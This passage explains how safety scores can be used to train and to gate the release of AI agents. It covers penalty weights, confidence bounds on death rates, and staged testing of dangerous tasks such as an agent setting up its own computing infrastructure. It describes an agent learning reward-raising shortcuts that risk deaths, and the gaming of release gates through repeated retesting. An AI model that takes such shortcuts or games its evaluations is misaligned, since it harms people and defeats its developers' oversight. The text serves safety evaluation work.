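Developers can also use a score to train an agent. Suppose the agent earns one point for each task it completes and loses points for violations according to their severity weights. If a shortcut lets it complete ten more tasks and the penalty for a death is 24 points, taking the shortcut raises its expected score as long as the chance of causing a death is below 10/24, about 42 percent. Raising the penalty to one million points lowers that threshold to 1 in 100,000.

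When a score is used to train an agent, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for a grave harm. This isn't always wrong, since people also accept tiny risks of death for convenience. But the agent may learn shortcuts that nobody thought of when setting the weights, so a weight that ranks existing agents sensibly may still work very badly as a penalty in training.

The worst-case score would be dangerous as a penalty because an agent that has misled one user would get no further penalty for misleading others, and one that has caused a death would get none for causing another. A training penalty has to increase with each additional harm, even if the developer thinks that no number of misleading replies is as bad as a death.

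When a score is used as a release gate, the developer sets a limit on the rate of grave violations and doesn't release an agent that may exceed it, however many tasks the agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat safety as a hard constraint. The limit has to be above zero, because almost every action carries some risk of death.

Suppose the limit is one death in 1,000 episodes, and the developer wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower. The number of episodes necessary depends on how many deaths occur during the test:

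| Deaths in the test | Episodes needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.06% |

None of the three agents passes after 1,000 episodes, not even A and C, which caused no deaths. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, notes that the number of episodes needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests continuing a test only while the system still has a realistic chance of passing.

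The rules for continuing to test have to be fixed in advance. If the developer required only 1,000 episodes without a death, an agent that causes a death once in 1,000 episodes would pass at least one of five attempts about 90 percent of the time. A developer who can keep retesting an agent until it passes can in effect get it through the gate by paying for more tests.

A gate must also account for how people will use the agent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers dangerous tasks with several stages, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers start the agent at each stage and see whether it reaches the next one. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in actual use sends the agent back to the start, testers can be 97.5 percent confident that it has at most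 a 1 percent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.
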